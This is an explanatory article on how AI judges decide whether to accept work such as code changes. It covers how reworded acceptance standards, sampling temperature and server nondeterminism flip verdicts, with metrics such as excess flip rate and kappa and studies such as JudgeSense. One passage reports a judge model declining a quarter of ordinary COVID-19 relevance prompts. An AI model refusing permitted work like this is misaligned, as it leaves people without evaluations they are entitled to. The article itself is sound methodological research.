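# How the wording of an acceptance standard changes whether AI reviewers approve or reject the same work

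## How a model comes to approve or reject a piece of work

Software companies and AI developers now use language models to decide whether to accept a piece of work, such as an answer to a question, a change to a program, or the record of a task that an AI agent has finished. Someone writes an acceptance standard, and the model reads it together with the work, then approves or rejects the work. The same work can pass under one standard and fail under another. The cause is sometimes a defect in the model and sometimes a stricter standard.

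A model in this role is a *judge*, and the piece of work in front of it is the *artifact*. The *acceptance standard* is the whole text that tells the judge what an artifact must satisfy. One requirement within it is a *criterion*, and a standard laid out as a list of criteria or score levels is a *rubric*. The judge's decision is its *verdict*. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), by You, Cai and colleagues, puts the arrangement in one line:

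ŷ = J(x, C)

Here J is the judge, x the artifact, ŷ the verdict, and C everything else the judge receives. C contains the acceptance standard, usually the original question and an output format instruction, and perhaps a reference answer. To study the effect of wording, a researcher keeps x fixed, changes only the acceptance standard in C, and checks whether ŷ changes.

A few groups were already using models as graders in early 2023, but Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the practice and were the first to study it systematically, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted to compare chatbots on open-ended questions, which have no answer key and are slow and expensive for humans to grade. They gave several chatbots MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and had GPT-4 judge the answers. GPT-4's preferences matched those of human voters more than 80%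 of the time, about as often as the humans matched each other.

In the pairwise version of the MT-Bench prompts, an AI judge reads a question and two answers, then returns a letter for the better answer or for a tie. In the single-answer version, it returns a score from 1 to 10, and someone must set a passing mark before that score can count as an approval. Many later systems have the judge answer yes or no. The acceptance standard in the MT-Bench prompts is one sentence that lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, without specifying how to weigh them.

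Zheng and colleagues also wrote other prompts for judging mathematics. GPT-4 judged two answers to each of ten problems, seeing them in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases under the default prompt, in 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, and in 3 when the prompt included a reference answer. The sample is tiny, and the new prompts changed several things at once, including cutting the list of qualities to correctness and helpfulness, so the result can't be attributed to wording. It does show how much the text around a piece of work can affect the verdict.

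A judge that only reads code can miss failures, since a change can look right on the page and fail when it runs. An *agent reviewer* is a judge that can also run code, open files or read an agent's record of actions before it decides. You et al. describe the review as a loop in which the reviewer picks a check, adds the result to what it knows, and then either picks another check or gives its verdict. The wording of the standard can therefore affect both which checks the reviewer runs and how it weighs what it finds.

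Giving a reviewer tools doesn't always improve its verdicts. *AgentHorizon* (2026), a test of judges on long computer tasks, measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on good work and its accuracy on failed work. Random guessing scores 50%. The best agent reviewer, built on GPT-5.5, reached 80.9%. Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller open model, scored 70.4% as an agent reviewer, lower than the 77.6% it scored when it judged directly.

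### Where a verdict has consequences

In benchmarks, verdicts become the scores people use to compare models. *WeaveBench* (2026), another test of computer-using agents, takes its scores from an agent reviewer that starts afresh for every case, opens the files the tested agent produced and reviews the steps it took. One of the paper's authors spot-checked each verdict against the record.

Verdicts can be used to train the next model. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical set-up in which a judge answers yes or no to each criterion, a program computes a weighted sum of the answers, and the total becomes the reward that the model in training learns to increase. *Rubricon* (2026) reports training runs of one Qwen model with the same data and recipe but rubrics from two different generators. The run with Rubricon's rubrics scored higher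 on held-out medical tasks at every checkpoint. Those rubrics differed in content as well as phrasing, so the result is evidence that the standard matters, but only weak evidence about the effect of wording alone.

Approval is most literal in code review, where a programmer proposes a change, called a pull request or merge request, and the change joins the shared code (it "merges") after someone approves it. In September 2026 the code-hosting site GitHub let its AI assistant, Copilot, approve changes. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), a Copilot approval can count toward the number of approvals a project requires, though the feature is off by default. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has an AI reviewer that tags findings by severity but leaves approval to people because, according to the company's *Bringing Code Review to Claude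 Code*, "that's still a human call".

The internet company Cloudflare lets its AI code reviewer block changes. Reimann, in *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI*, reports that the reviewer flagged close to 230,000 departures from the company's standards in 2026 and withheld approval over almost 16,000 of them, about 7%. The outcome depended partly on one word in the requirement. A finding can block a change only if the standard has reached the "enforced" stage and the requirement uses the word MUST, while a requirement that uses SHOULD produces advice.

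Some agents keep working until a judge approves. In *Harness engineering* (2026), Ryan Lopopolo, an engineer at OpenAI, describes a team whose coding agent, Codex, asks other agents for reviews and revises its change until they all approve. Lopopolo says the team merged roughly 1,500 pull requests in five months this way, and human review was optional. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* documents a simpler loop. The user types a completion condition, and after each turn a small model returns "not yet met", "met" or "impossible". This judge reads only the conversation and can't open files, so a test result counts only if the working agent has displayed it there.

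The two possible errors in such a loop have quite different consequences. If the judge rejects an artifact that meets the standard (a *false rejection*), this leads to another, unnecessary round of work. If the judge approves an artifact that falls short (a *false acceptance*), the work ends early, and possibly no human looks at the artifact afterwards.

### "Done" for every item and "done" for this one

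Software teams had to define "finished" long before models reviewed anything, and they ended up with two separate documents. Their terms come largely from Scrum, a framework for building products in cycles of a month or less.

The *definition of done* is a team's fixed list of conditions that every piece of work must meet before it counts as finished. Under *The Scrum Guide* (Schwaber and Sutherland, 2020), a team can't release an item that misses the definition, or even present it at the Sprint Review, where the team shows stakeholders the results of a cycle. Real Python's sample definition requires that a colleague has reviewed the code, the automated tests pass and cover at least 80% of it, the documentation is current, static analysis produces no high-severity warnings, and the team has tried the change on a staging server.

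*Acceptance criteria* describe what a single item must do. Real Python's example is "a valid discount code reduces the cart total". The Scrum.org article *What Is the Difference Between the Definition of Done and Acceptance Criteria?* (2024) points out that acceptance criteria aren't officially part of Scrum. The person responsible for the product usually writes them, while the whole team writes the definition of done. An item has to meet both its acceptance criteria and the definition of done.

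A judge can use either document only if someone puts it in the prompt or gives the judge a way to open it. If someone writes "check that this is done" and attaches only the acceptance criteria, the judge has to guess what the other document contains.

### A coupon that works twice

Take a small function from a hypothetical online shop. The written requirement has two sentences: "Reduce the order total by the coupon's percentage. Refuse expired coupons." An agent submits this:

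```python
def apply_coupon(order, coupon, today):
    if today > coupon.expires:
        raise CouponExpired(coupon.code)
    order.total = order.total * (100 - coupon.percent) / 100
    return order
```

A 20% coupon takes a $100 order down to $80. If the customer enters the coupon a second time, the total drops to $64, and a third time, to $51.20, because the function doesn't record that the order has already been discounted. Suppose that nothing else in the shop's code prevents this either. The requirement doesn't cover repeat use. Most shop owners would presumably call this a bug, though a shop could want discounts to stack.

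If the standard is whether the function *meets the written requirement*, a judge should approve it, because both sentences of the requirement hold. A judge that rejects the function over repeat use has added its own criterion. Under this standard that is a false rejection, even if the remark might be useful as a comment.

Whether *it works* is harder to determine. A valid coupon lowers the total and an expired one raises an error, so the function works in the sense that it does what it was built to do, but not in the sense that the shop can rely on it. Two careful judges could disagree without either making a mistake, because the phrase doesn't specify which sense applies.

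Whether code is *ready to merge* depends on the team's own rules. Real Python's sample list includes nothing about repeat use, so the function could meet every item as long as the reviewing colleague raised no objection. Cloudflare's rubric, printed in full in *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), is based on how serious a fault is. A single "critical" fault, one that will cause an outage or that someone can exploit, blocks the merge. A lone "warning", which is a measurable regression or a concrete risk, still gets approval with a comment because the company deliberately biased the rubric toward approval. Customers can clearly exploit a coupon that works twice, which suggests a "critical" fault, but a reviewer that classed it as a concrete risk to revenue would approve the same code.

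The function fails the last standard, *no problems can be found*, as would nearly any other work. A determined judge could also object that the code never rounds to whole cents or checks that the percentage is between 0 and 100. The verdict under this standard depends on how hard the judge looks as well as on the code.

Gaps like the missing line about repeat use also turn up in real tasks. *AgentHorizon* includes a case in which an agent doing a project-management job also posted to a company-wide channel, which the user hadn't requested. A judge built on Claude Opus 4.7 called the task a success, and one built on GPT-5.5 rejected it. The paper presents the Opus verdict as an error. This disagreement is between two models rather than two wordings, but here too each judge had to decide for itself whether something outside the request should count.

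### Four ways to change the wording

The verdict on the coupon function may flip after someone edits the prompt. Whether that is a fault depends on what the edit changed.

| Change | Before | After | Should the decision change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent rewording | "Approve the code if it meets the written requirement." | "If the code satisfies the requirement as written, approve it." | No |
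| Reversed question | "Does the code meet the written requirement?" | "Does the code fail to meet the written requirement?" | No. The answer goes from yes to no, and both mean approve |
| Moved threshold | "Block the merge only for critical faults." | "Block the merge for any fault rated warning or worse." | Yes, if the judge rates repeat use as a warning |
| Different standard | "Approve the code if it meets the written requirement." | "Approve the code if it meets the written requirement and each coupon works only once per order." | Yes, from approve to reject |

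An *equivalent rewording* changes a standard's words or layout but not what it requires. Turning a paragraph into bullet points usually qualifies, but swapping "must" for "should" would not qualify at Cloudflare, because it would change what blocks a merge.

A reversed question is equivalent only if it is the exact opposite of the original. The opposite of "the code meets every criterion" is "the code fails at least one criterion". "Is anything wrong with this code?" covers problems outside the requirement, so it isn't the exact reverse of "does it meet the requirement?", even though it sounds like it. On the coupon function, honest answers to those two questions lead to opposite decisions, so an experimenter who treats them as a matched pair will wrongly record the judge as inconsistent.

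The *threshold* is how good an artifact must be, or how serious a fault must be, before the verdict changes. Changing the threshold doesn't change the list of things to check. One testable prediction is that a stricter threshold may turn approvals into rejections but should never turn a rejection into an approval. Instructions about how to handle doubt are also part of the threshold. "Approve unless you find a violation" and "reject unless you can confirm compliance" lead to the same verdict when the judge is certain, but when it is unsure, the first leads to approval and the second to rejection.

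Changing the standard changes the criteria. Once the prompt includes the sentence about repeat use, a judge that still approves the coupon function commits a false acceptance. An artifact that meets both versions of the standard should be approved under both, so this kind of test needs artifacts that meet only one, like the coupon function.

Only the first two changes should leave every decision unchanged. Even then, some flips are unrelated to the edit, because a judge can contradict itself when the same prompt runs twice. Consistency alone is also a poor sign of quality. A judge that approved every artifact would pass any test built from rewordings and reversed questions, but it would still approve the coupon function after the team had added the line that forbids repeat use.

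## Telling the effect of wording from a judge's own inconsistency

Suppose someone runs a judge on 500 artifacts, rewords the acceptance standard, runs the judge again, and finds that 135 verdicts (27%) have changed. The new wording didn't cause all of those changes, because some of the verdicts would have changed even with the same prompt. To find out how many verdicts change without any rewording, the experimenter has to run the same prompt twice, which not every study of judge prompts does.

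### Why the same prompt can get two verdicts

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score yᵢ for every possible token i and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(yᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ / T)

T is the *temperature*, which the user can set. At a temperature of 1, the software draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. If the verdict is a single token, and "approve" has a probability of 70% and "reject" 30%, the judge will reject the artifact in about three runs out of ten. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) explains that, in theory, the same prompt should then always produce the same output.

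Hosted models often give different outputs for the same prompt, even when they are set to always pick the highest-scoring token. Horace He, in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), traced this mainly to changes in how busy the server is. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, so the tokens' scores shift very slightly from run to run. This usually makes no difference, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, the shift can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then continues from a different word.

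Horace He asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With software that always adds numbers in the same order, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test, this software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

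Runs can presumably diverge like this at many more points when a judge writes its reasoning before its verdict than when it writes only a label.

Some judges give the same verdicts every time they run the same prompt, so any flips between two prompts come from the change of prompt. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program that runs open models. Fifty trials of one test gave up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and only one in deterministic mode. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports that four small open judges changed none of 100 verdicts when the same prompt ran again, but changed between 19 and 47 when the two answers swapped places. In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), judges gave consistent verdicts over five identical runs, yet one built on Mistral 7B changed 18% of its verdicts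 under a prompt that left it freer to apply its own reasoning.

Hosted judges vary widely in how inconsistent they are. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four Gemini and Claude judges ten times each at temperature zero on the same cloud platform. Two runs disagreed on 0.13% of verdicts for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one benchmark and on 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another. Experimenters have no standard correction to subtract, so each experiment needs its own repeated runs.

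### Flip rate, repeat disagreement and excess flip rate

Let A and B be two wordings of a standard, and let the judge read the same n artifacts under each. The *flip rate* is the share of artifacts whose verdict differs between the two runs:

F(A, B) = (number of artifacts with different verdicts) / n

*Repeat disagreement* is the flip rate when exactly the same prompt runs twice. Writing A′ for a second run of A:

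R(A) = F(A, A′)

The *excess flip rate* is the flip rate between the two wordings minus the average repeat disagreement of the two:

E(A, B) = F(A, B) − [R(A) + R(B)] / 2

The reason for averaging is easiest to see with one artifact and a judge that can only approve or reject. Suppose the judge approves the artifact with probability p under wording A and q under wording B, and that the runs are independent. Then:

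F(A, B) = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

R(A) = 2p(1 − p) and R(B) = 2q(1 − q)

E(A, B) = (p − q)²

So the expected excess is zero exactly when the wording doesn't change the chance of approval. If a judge is split 50:50 on whether the coupon function "works" and stays that way after a rewording, half of all pairs of runs will disagree, but the expected excess is zero. If the rewording lowers the chance of approval from 90% to 60%, the flip rate is 42%, the two repeat disagreements are 18% and 48%, and the excess is 9%.

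The excess flip rate therefore also isn't the share of artifacts whose verdict the wording changed. A drop of 30 percentage points in the chance of approval produces an excess of only 9 points, and small shifts spread over many artifacts add almost nothing to it. A wording that merely makes the judge steadier also produces an excess. If one wording leaves the judge split 50:50 and another makes it approve every time, the excess is 25 points, so it helps to report the repeat disagreements next to the excess.

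A low flip rate can make a judge look better than it is. Imagine a judge that approves 95% of artifacts in every run but picks the other 5% at random. Two runs will agree on about 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of artifacts, though the verdicts contain no information. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this kind of agreement:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement (1 minus the flip rate), and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each verdict occurs. Kappa is 1 for full agreement and 0 for chance agreement, so the judge in the example scores about 0. The correction can be large. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges with human graders and found that "85% agreement" on MT-Bench corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48.

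Kappa can also understate a judge's consistency. In *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026), judges repeatedly checked whether headlines began with an active verb. The repeated runs agreed 99.8% of the time, but a version of kappa for more than two runs was only 0.523. When nearly all verdicts are the same, chance agreement is close to 100%, so a few changed verdicts lower kappa sharply. Raw agreement and kappa are more informative together than either is alone.

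Neither of them measures whether the verdicts are right. Norman and colleagues found two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that had self-agreement above 0.95 but favored answers based on their position. Their verdicts departed from an even split between the two positions by 19 and 12.5 percentage points.

### Eight sets of instructions, each run at least twice

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, measured how often a judge disagreed with itself on repeat runs and how new instructions changed its verdicts, using the same material for both. The material was 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge decides which of two chatbot answers is better. About half the prompts were on coding and half on mathematics, and each had one fixed answer from GPT-4.1 mini and one from o3-mini. The judge, a fixed version of GPT-4.1 at temperature zero, read each pair in both orders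 and chose one of five labels each time, from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better". Yorke scored the labels from −2 to 2 and averaged the two readings. A positive average counted as a win for GPT-4.1 mini, a negative one as a loss, and zero as a tie.

Yorke tested eight setups by varying three parts of the instructions: the criteria, whether the judge reasons before its verdict or returns only a label, and whether the prompt includes a short note describing the material as a coding-assistance task. Under the default criteria, the judge writes its own answer first, looks for mistakes, and then considers helpfulness, relevance, concision and creativity. The accuracy-first criteria make correctness the main test and drop the step where the judge writes its own answer. On a single day in October 2026, Yorke ran the default setup three times and each of the others twice.

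| Setup | Outcomes that differ from default | The setup's own repeat disagreement | Excess flip rate | Change in total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | – | 21.2% | – | – |
| Default + coding description | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 points | +0.47 |
| Accuracy-first | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 points | −0.49 |
| Accuracy-first + coding description | 28.2% | 19.3% | 7.9 points | −0.35 |
| Label only | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 points | −4.09 |
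| Label only + coding description | 37.7% | 7.0% | 23.6 points | −3.52 |
| Accuracy-first, label only | 46.6% | 2.0% | 35.0 points | −3.96 |
| Accuracy-first, label only + coding description | 44.3% | 3.4% | 32.0 points | −3.71 |

Running the default setup again, with nothing changed, altered the outcome on 21.2% of prompts. The accuracy-first criteria altered 26.9%, which looks like a large effect until one subtracts the average of the two repeat disagreements:

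26.9 − (21.2 + 19.3) / 2 ≈ 6.7 percentage points

About three-quarters of the apparent effect was the judge's ordinary inconsistency. The rest is probably a real effect of the wording, since its 95% confidence interval, 4.4 to 9.1 points, excludes zero. A judge that puts correctness first is applying a different standard, so some of its verdicts should change, and the remaining effect can't be read as an error rate.

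The coding description is closer to a small edit, as it adds two short sentences and no criterion. On the coding prompts, where the description is true, the excess was 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero, so Yorke could not distinguish the description's effect from a rerun. On the mathematics prompts, where it is false, the excess was 5.5 points.

The label-only setups produced by far the largest excess. Most of it came from ties, which rose from 18.5% of outcomes to 43.5% under the default criteria. Only 4.0% of prompts switched from one winner to the other. These judges were also much more consistent across repeated runs, which fits the idea that a longer written explanation gives runs more chances to diverge. But the label-only prompt under the default criteria also dropped the judge's own answer and the instruction to correct mistakes, so the experiment can't show whether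 the written reasoning made the difference. The accuracy-first prompt also changed several instructions at once, so the excess rates in the table reflect whole sets of instructions and can't be attributed to a particular phrase.

One programming prompt in the study shows how easily a single run can mislead. The prompt came with three worked examples, so Yorke could run both submissions. The one from GPT-4.1 mini failed all three, and the one from o3-mini passed all three. In an earlier set of runs in May, the default setup gave the failing code a decisive win, while the accuracy-first setup preferred the working code. Anyone who stopped there would have credited the new criteria. But when Yorke repeated the default setup in August, it preferred the working code too. (The model behind the name may have changed between May and August, so this wasn't a perfect repeat.)

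### Why totals hide the flips, and where the flips gather

The total score in Yorke's study runs from 0 to 100, where 50 means the two models are level. The three default runs scored 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50. From these scores alone, the judge appears quite stable.

The total moves so little because the flips mostly cancel. Between the first two default runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 of them toward GPT-4.1 mini and 49 toward o3-mini. Each flip also has very little effect on the total; going from a tie to the narrowest possible win adds about 0.025 points. The accuracy-first criteria changed more outcomes than a rerun did, but they moved the total by less than half a point.

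Ayyagari found the same pattern with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. Two runs disagreed on 4.9% of Arena-Hard verdicts, but the top one, top three and top five of the ten models were the same in every run. But with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the top three differed in at least half of all pairs of runs. When Yorke placed GPT-4.1 mini among 27 other models, its rank varied across the three default runs (11th, 7th and 11th) because several neighboring models had similar scores.

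A stable total may be enough for a leaderboard, but it's not much help in deciding acceptance. A team merges or rejects one code change at a time, and wrongly approving one change doesn't cancel wrongly rejecting another.

Verdicts change between runs mostly on close calls. Yorke used a third default run to measure how strongly the judge preferred one answer, then counted how often the other two runs disagreed. They disagreed on 43.4% of the prompts that the third run had scored as exact ties and on 33.8% of those half a point from a tie. At the three larger margins, the figures were 17.6%, 4.3% and 5.5%. A small change in the judge's reasoning is enough to change the verdict on a near-tie, but not on a clear win. Ayyagari found a similar pattern. Only 12.5% of Gemini's Arena-Hard comparisons changed in ten runs, and on those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. A judge that approves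 or rejects work should also be less consistent near its passing mark, though neither study tested that.

This makes it hard to apply an average flip rate from one set of artifacts to another. Yorke deliberately chose two models with nearly equal published scores, so the material contained many close calls. Each outcome also combined two readings by the judge. A set of mostly excellent or mostly broken artifacts would probably produce far fewer flips.

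### Fifty trials per question

Two or three repeats can measure average inconsistency but not how a judge behaves on a single item. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used only 29 questions, but its two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared the same two answers to each question 50 times at a temperature of 1. The answers were close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when the judges graded them separately.

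Yagubyan reports a mean "flip rate" of 13.6%, defined as the share of trials that went against the judge's majority verdict. This is smaller than the rate at which two trials disagree with each other. If a judge goes against its majority verdict in 10% of trials, two random trials will disagree 18% of the time. Measured by disagreement between two trials, Yagubyan's judges were inconsistent on between 13.6% and 27.2% of comparisons. The order of the two answers also varied at random between trials, so some flips came from the judges' preference for a position and wouldn't occur with an identical prompt.

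The rate varied widely between questions. The median question had a rate of 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but about 28% of questions were above 20% and one reached 56%. At temperature zero, the mean rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Majority votes made the verdicts more reliable. Across all questions, an 11-trial vote matched the 50-trial verdict 95% of the time, but on the less stable half of the questions it took 15 trials to reach 90%.

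Yagubyan also tested a second prompt that was meant to be equivalent, on ten questions with 20 trials per prompt. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases (25%), counting each judge separately. Comparing majorities removes some of the random variation, but Yagubyan doesn't report how often two batches of 20 trials under the same prompt would disagree. Elsewhere, a 20-trial vote matched the 50-trial verdict about 97% of the time, which suggests that chance might explain one or two of the five changes. The second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so it was more than a rewording. The result is some evidence that wording matters, but 25% is a poor estimate of how often it changes the verdict.

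### A steady verdict with shifting reasons

A judge can also give the same verdict every time while its reasons change. Shergadwala, a researcher at the business software company Workday, built two test applications, one that writes performance reviews and one that writes career statements. Four judges answered yes-or-no questions about 320 of these texts, 90 times per text at temperature zero. Average agreement between runs was above 99%, much higher than in Yorke's study. Most questions were about a single specific property, which may leave less room for close calls than asking which of two good answers is better.

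Shergadwala also grouped the judges' written reasons and measured what share of the runs fell into the largest group. For the question of whether a review had at most 200 words, that share was 19%. A judge might count 185 words in one run and 192 in the next. At least one count must be wrong, but the answer is yes both times because both are below 200. For a text of 199 words, similar miscounting could change the verdict. Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for such checks.

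Not all variation in reasons is a fault. For the question of whether a career statement felt action-oriented, the largest group held only 35% of runs, partly because a judge might quote "transform" in one run and "lead" in another, and both could be good evidence. The word-count case is more serious because it shows that near-zero disagreement between repeat runs doesn't establish that the judge carried out the check.

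### Whether rigid answer matching explains the flips

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity of language models to wording comes from how researchers score the answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 phrasings of the prompt. Many benchmarks use rigid scoring rules, such as a program that looks for an answer in one particular format, so a right answer in an unexpected format gets no credit. Rephrasing a question can therefore change a model's score by changing only the format of its answer.

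The effect was sometimes large. On a set of science questions called ARC-Challenge, the measured accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 phrasings when rigid rules scored its answers, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a language model judged Gemma-2's answers by meaning, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. On mathematics problems, the rules could recognize equivalent expressions and gave rankings about as stable as the judge's, so the problem was with crude rules in particular.

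This is a good objection to many older studies, but it mostly doesn't apply to judges that return a fixed label, because a program that only has to find "yes" or "no" is unlikely to misread the output. In Yorke's October runs, the program found a verdict in 16,996 of 17,000 outputs, and the comparisons left out the prompts with missing verdicts. Ayyagari forced the judges to fill in a verdict field, got valid verdicts at least 99.8% of the time, and still found flips.

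The objection does apply where the output format is loose. In one of Ayyagari's pilot tests, a Gemini judge wrote its verdict as free text, and about 24% of its outputs were unreadable, mostly because they hit the length limit. Counting those as rejections would have created flips unrelated to the judge's opinion. The rule that converts labels into outcomes can also create flips. Yorke counted a tie in one order and a slight preference in the other as a win. Counting those cases as ties lowered the default setup's repeat disagreement from 21.2% to 19.3%, so the rule explains about two of the 21 percentage points.

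Hua and colleagues changed the prompt for the model that answers the questions and kept the judge's prompt the same for all 12 phrasings. Their results support using judges to score answers, but they can't show whether a judge would keep its verdict if its own standard were reworded. The benchmark JudgeSense tests that directly.

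## The same standard in different words

JudgeSense is a benchmark built to measure how often a judge changes its verdict when an instruction changes in wording but asks for the same thing. It has 880 items from datasets that people had already labeled, divided into four tasks. Judges decide whether a statement is true (250 items), rate the coherence of a text from 1 to 5 (250), pick the passage that better fits a medical search query (250), or pick the better of two chatbot answers (130). Each task has five wordings of the instruction, and every item runs under two of them. One pair for the true-or-false task, which the benchmark calls factuality, is:

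- "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only."
- "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

JudgeSense also sends the identical prompt again. Its score is a judge's agreement across the two wordings minus its agreement across the identical prompts, which is the negative of the excess flip rate. A score of −0.05 means that agreement was five percentage points lower after rewording than after a rerun. The losses in agreement below omit the minus sign.

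Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer on all 250 factuality statements when the same prompt ran again. Under a second wording, 11 answers changed, so agreement fell to 95.6%, a loss of 4.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.2). On coherence, it repeated 99.8% of its ratings under an identical prompt but only 79.2% under a different wording, a loss of 20.6 points. The loss was 8.1 points on choosing the better answer and 5.8 points on choosing the more relevant passage.

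The full experiment covered 25 judges, nearly all at temperature zero.

| Task | Possible answers | Judges averaged | Average loss | Clearly above 0.02, grouping judges by vendor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 1 to 5 | 19 | 0.181 | Yes |
| Factuality | Yes or no | 24 | 0.057 | Yes |
| Preference | A or B | 20 | 0.045 | No, narrowly |
| Relevance | A or B | 24 | 0.034 | No |

The grouping matters because seven of the 25 judges come from one company, Alibaba, and models from the same company share training data and methods. Counting them as independent evidence makes the averages look more certain than they are. Without the grouping, the losses on all four tasks exceed 0.02, which JudgeSense's developers chose, after seeing the first judge's results, as the smallest loss that matters in practice. All four losses are also distinguishable from zero, but this is easy to achieve because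 the expected loss is above zero whenever two prompts shift a judge's chances at all.

Older JudgeSense figures still circulate but are not usable. The developers withdrew the first version's data after finding faults in its design. One factuality instruction asked whether a text contained errors, the reverse of the wording it was compared with, so a judge that answered both correctly said "yes" to one and "no" to the other, which the benchmark recorded as a disagreement. In the tasks with two candidates, the correct one always came first, and most judges got perfect consistency scores that reflected only this order. The first version's general conclusion, that the task matters more than the choice of judge, was based on three judges made by one company. With 25 judges, the two matter about equally.

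### Why an erratic judge can look robust

Llama 3.1 8B gave the same coherence rating under both wordings 66.8% of the time, and one hosted copy of DeepSeek V4 Flash did so 62.8% of the time. The loss, which is the drop in agreement when the wording changed, was 0.332 for Llama, the largest in the experiment, but only 0.002 for DeepSeek. Llama repeated every rating when the prompt stayed the same, so all of its changes were attributed to the wording. DeepSeek repeated only 63.0% of its ratings under an unchanged prompt, so its ratings changed almost as often without a new wording as with one.

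The subtraction also shrinks the measured effect of wording on a noisy judge, because the expected excess is the square of the change in the judge's chance of saying "yes". If a perfectly steady judge says "yes" under one wording and "no" under the other, the excess is 1. If a noisy judge goes from a 60% chance of "yes" to a 40% chance, its most likely answer also reverses, but the excess is only 0.04. An excess near zero can therefore mean that the judge is unaffected by the wording or that its verdicts are too random to show an effect. JudgeSense leaves out of its averages any result where the judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time, which removed 11 of 98 results.

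Rewording a standard can also change whether the reviewer gives a readable verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer 24.7% of the relevance prompts, which were all about COVID-19 research, while Haiku declined none. When Sonnet did attempt an answer, 32.7% of its outputs were unreadable under one wording and 12.2% under the other, so most of its apparent loss of 0.158 on that task does not reflect its judgment. An acceptance system needs a rule for missing or unreadable verdicts, because silently counting them as rejections would make the effect of the wording look much larger than it is.

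### Yes or no, and one to five

The factuality task is the closest of the four to an approval decision. The judge reads one text and gives one of two answers about whether it meets a condition, whereas in the relevance and preference tasks it compares two texts. If the average loss of 0.057 carried over, a team that reworded its standard and reran 1,000 artifacts would see about 57 more changed verdicts than from rerunning them with the original wording. This is a rough guide at best, because the statements in the benchmark are short and a judge has far more to weigh in a code change.

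Judges also varied widely around the average. Gemma 4 31B lost 0.012 on factuality and Magistral Small lost 0.140, so the choice of judge could matter more than the phrasing.

Ratings from 1 to 5 change more mainly because there are more neighboring answers to change to. Most of the disagreements in coherence ratings were a single point. JudgeSense recalculated the loss after merging 4 and 5 into "high" and 1 to 3 into "low". The loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074, which is about 1.3 times the loss on factuality. The merged ratings match the decisions of a team that approves everything rated 4 or above. For that team, a change from 4 to 5 makes no difference, but a change from 3 to 4 turns a rejection into an approval. A different passing mark would give a different loss.

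Coherence is also hard to judge correctly. The best judge matched the human rating 45.2% of the time, while answering "4" every time would have matched it 34.8% of the time.

The small losses in consistency on yes-or-no tasks are weaker evidence of robustness than they look, because a yes-or-no verdict can hide a drop in the judge's confidence. Suppose a rewording lowers a judge's chance of answering "yes" from 95% to 60%. At temperature zero it still answers "yes", and the benchmark records perfect consistency, even though another small change could now reverse the verdict. On a five-point scale, the same loss of confidence might lower the score from 5 to 4.

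### Bigger judges and agent harnesses

Larger models are not reliably steadier. Three Qwen 3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters lost 0.060, 0.042 and 0.044 on factuality. On relevance they lost 0.032, 0.004 and 0.036, so the middle model did best and the largest did worst. This is only one family, and JudgeSense includes no OpenAI models and few very large models, so the largest models may still be steadier. Newer models did not do worse as a group. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the smallest average loss among the 16 judges with usable results on all four tasks.

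The developers also ran Haiku through an agent harness, the software that turns a model into an agent by managing its prompts and tools. Its measured losses shrank by 40 to 86%, but its verdicts became less consistent:

| Task | Route | Same answer across wordings | Same answer on an identical prompt | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Direct | 95.6% | 100% | 0.044 |
| Factuality | Harness | 90.0% | 91.0% | 0.010 |
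| Coherence | Direct | 79.2% | 99.8% | 0.206 |
| Coherence | Harness | 56.0% | 68.4% | 0.124 |

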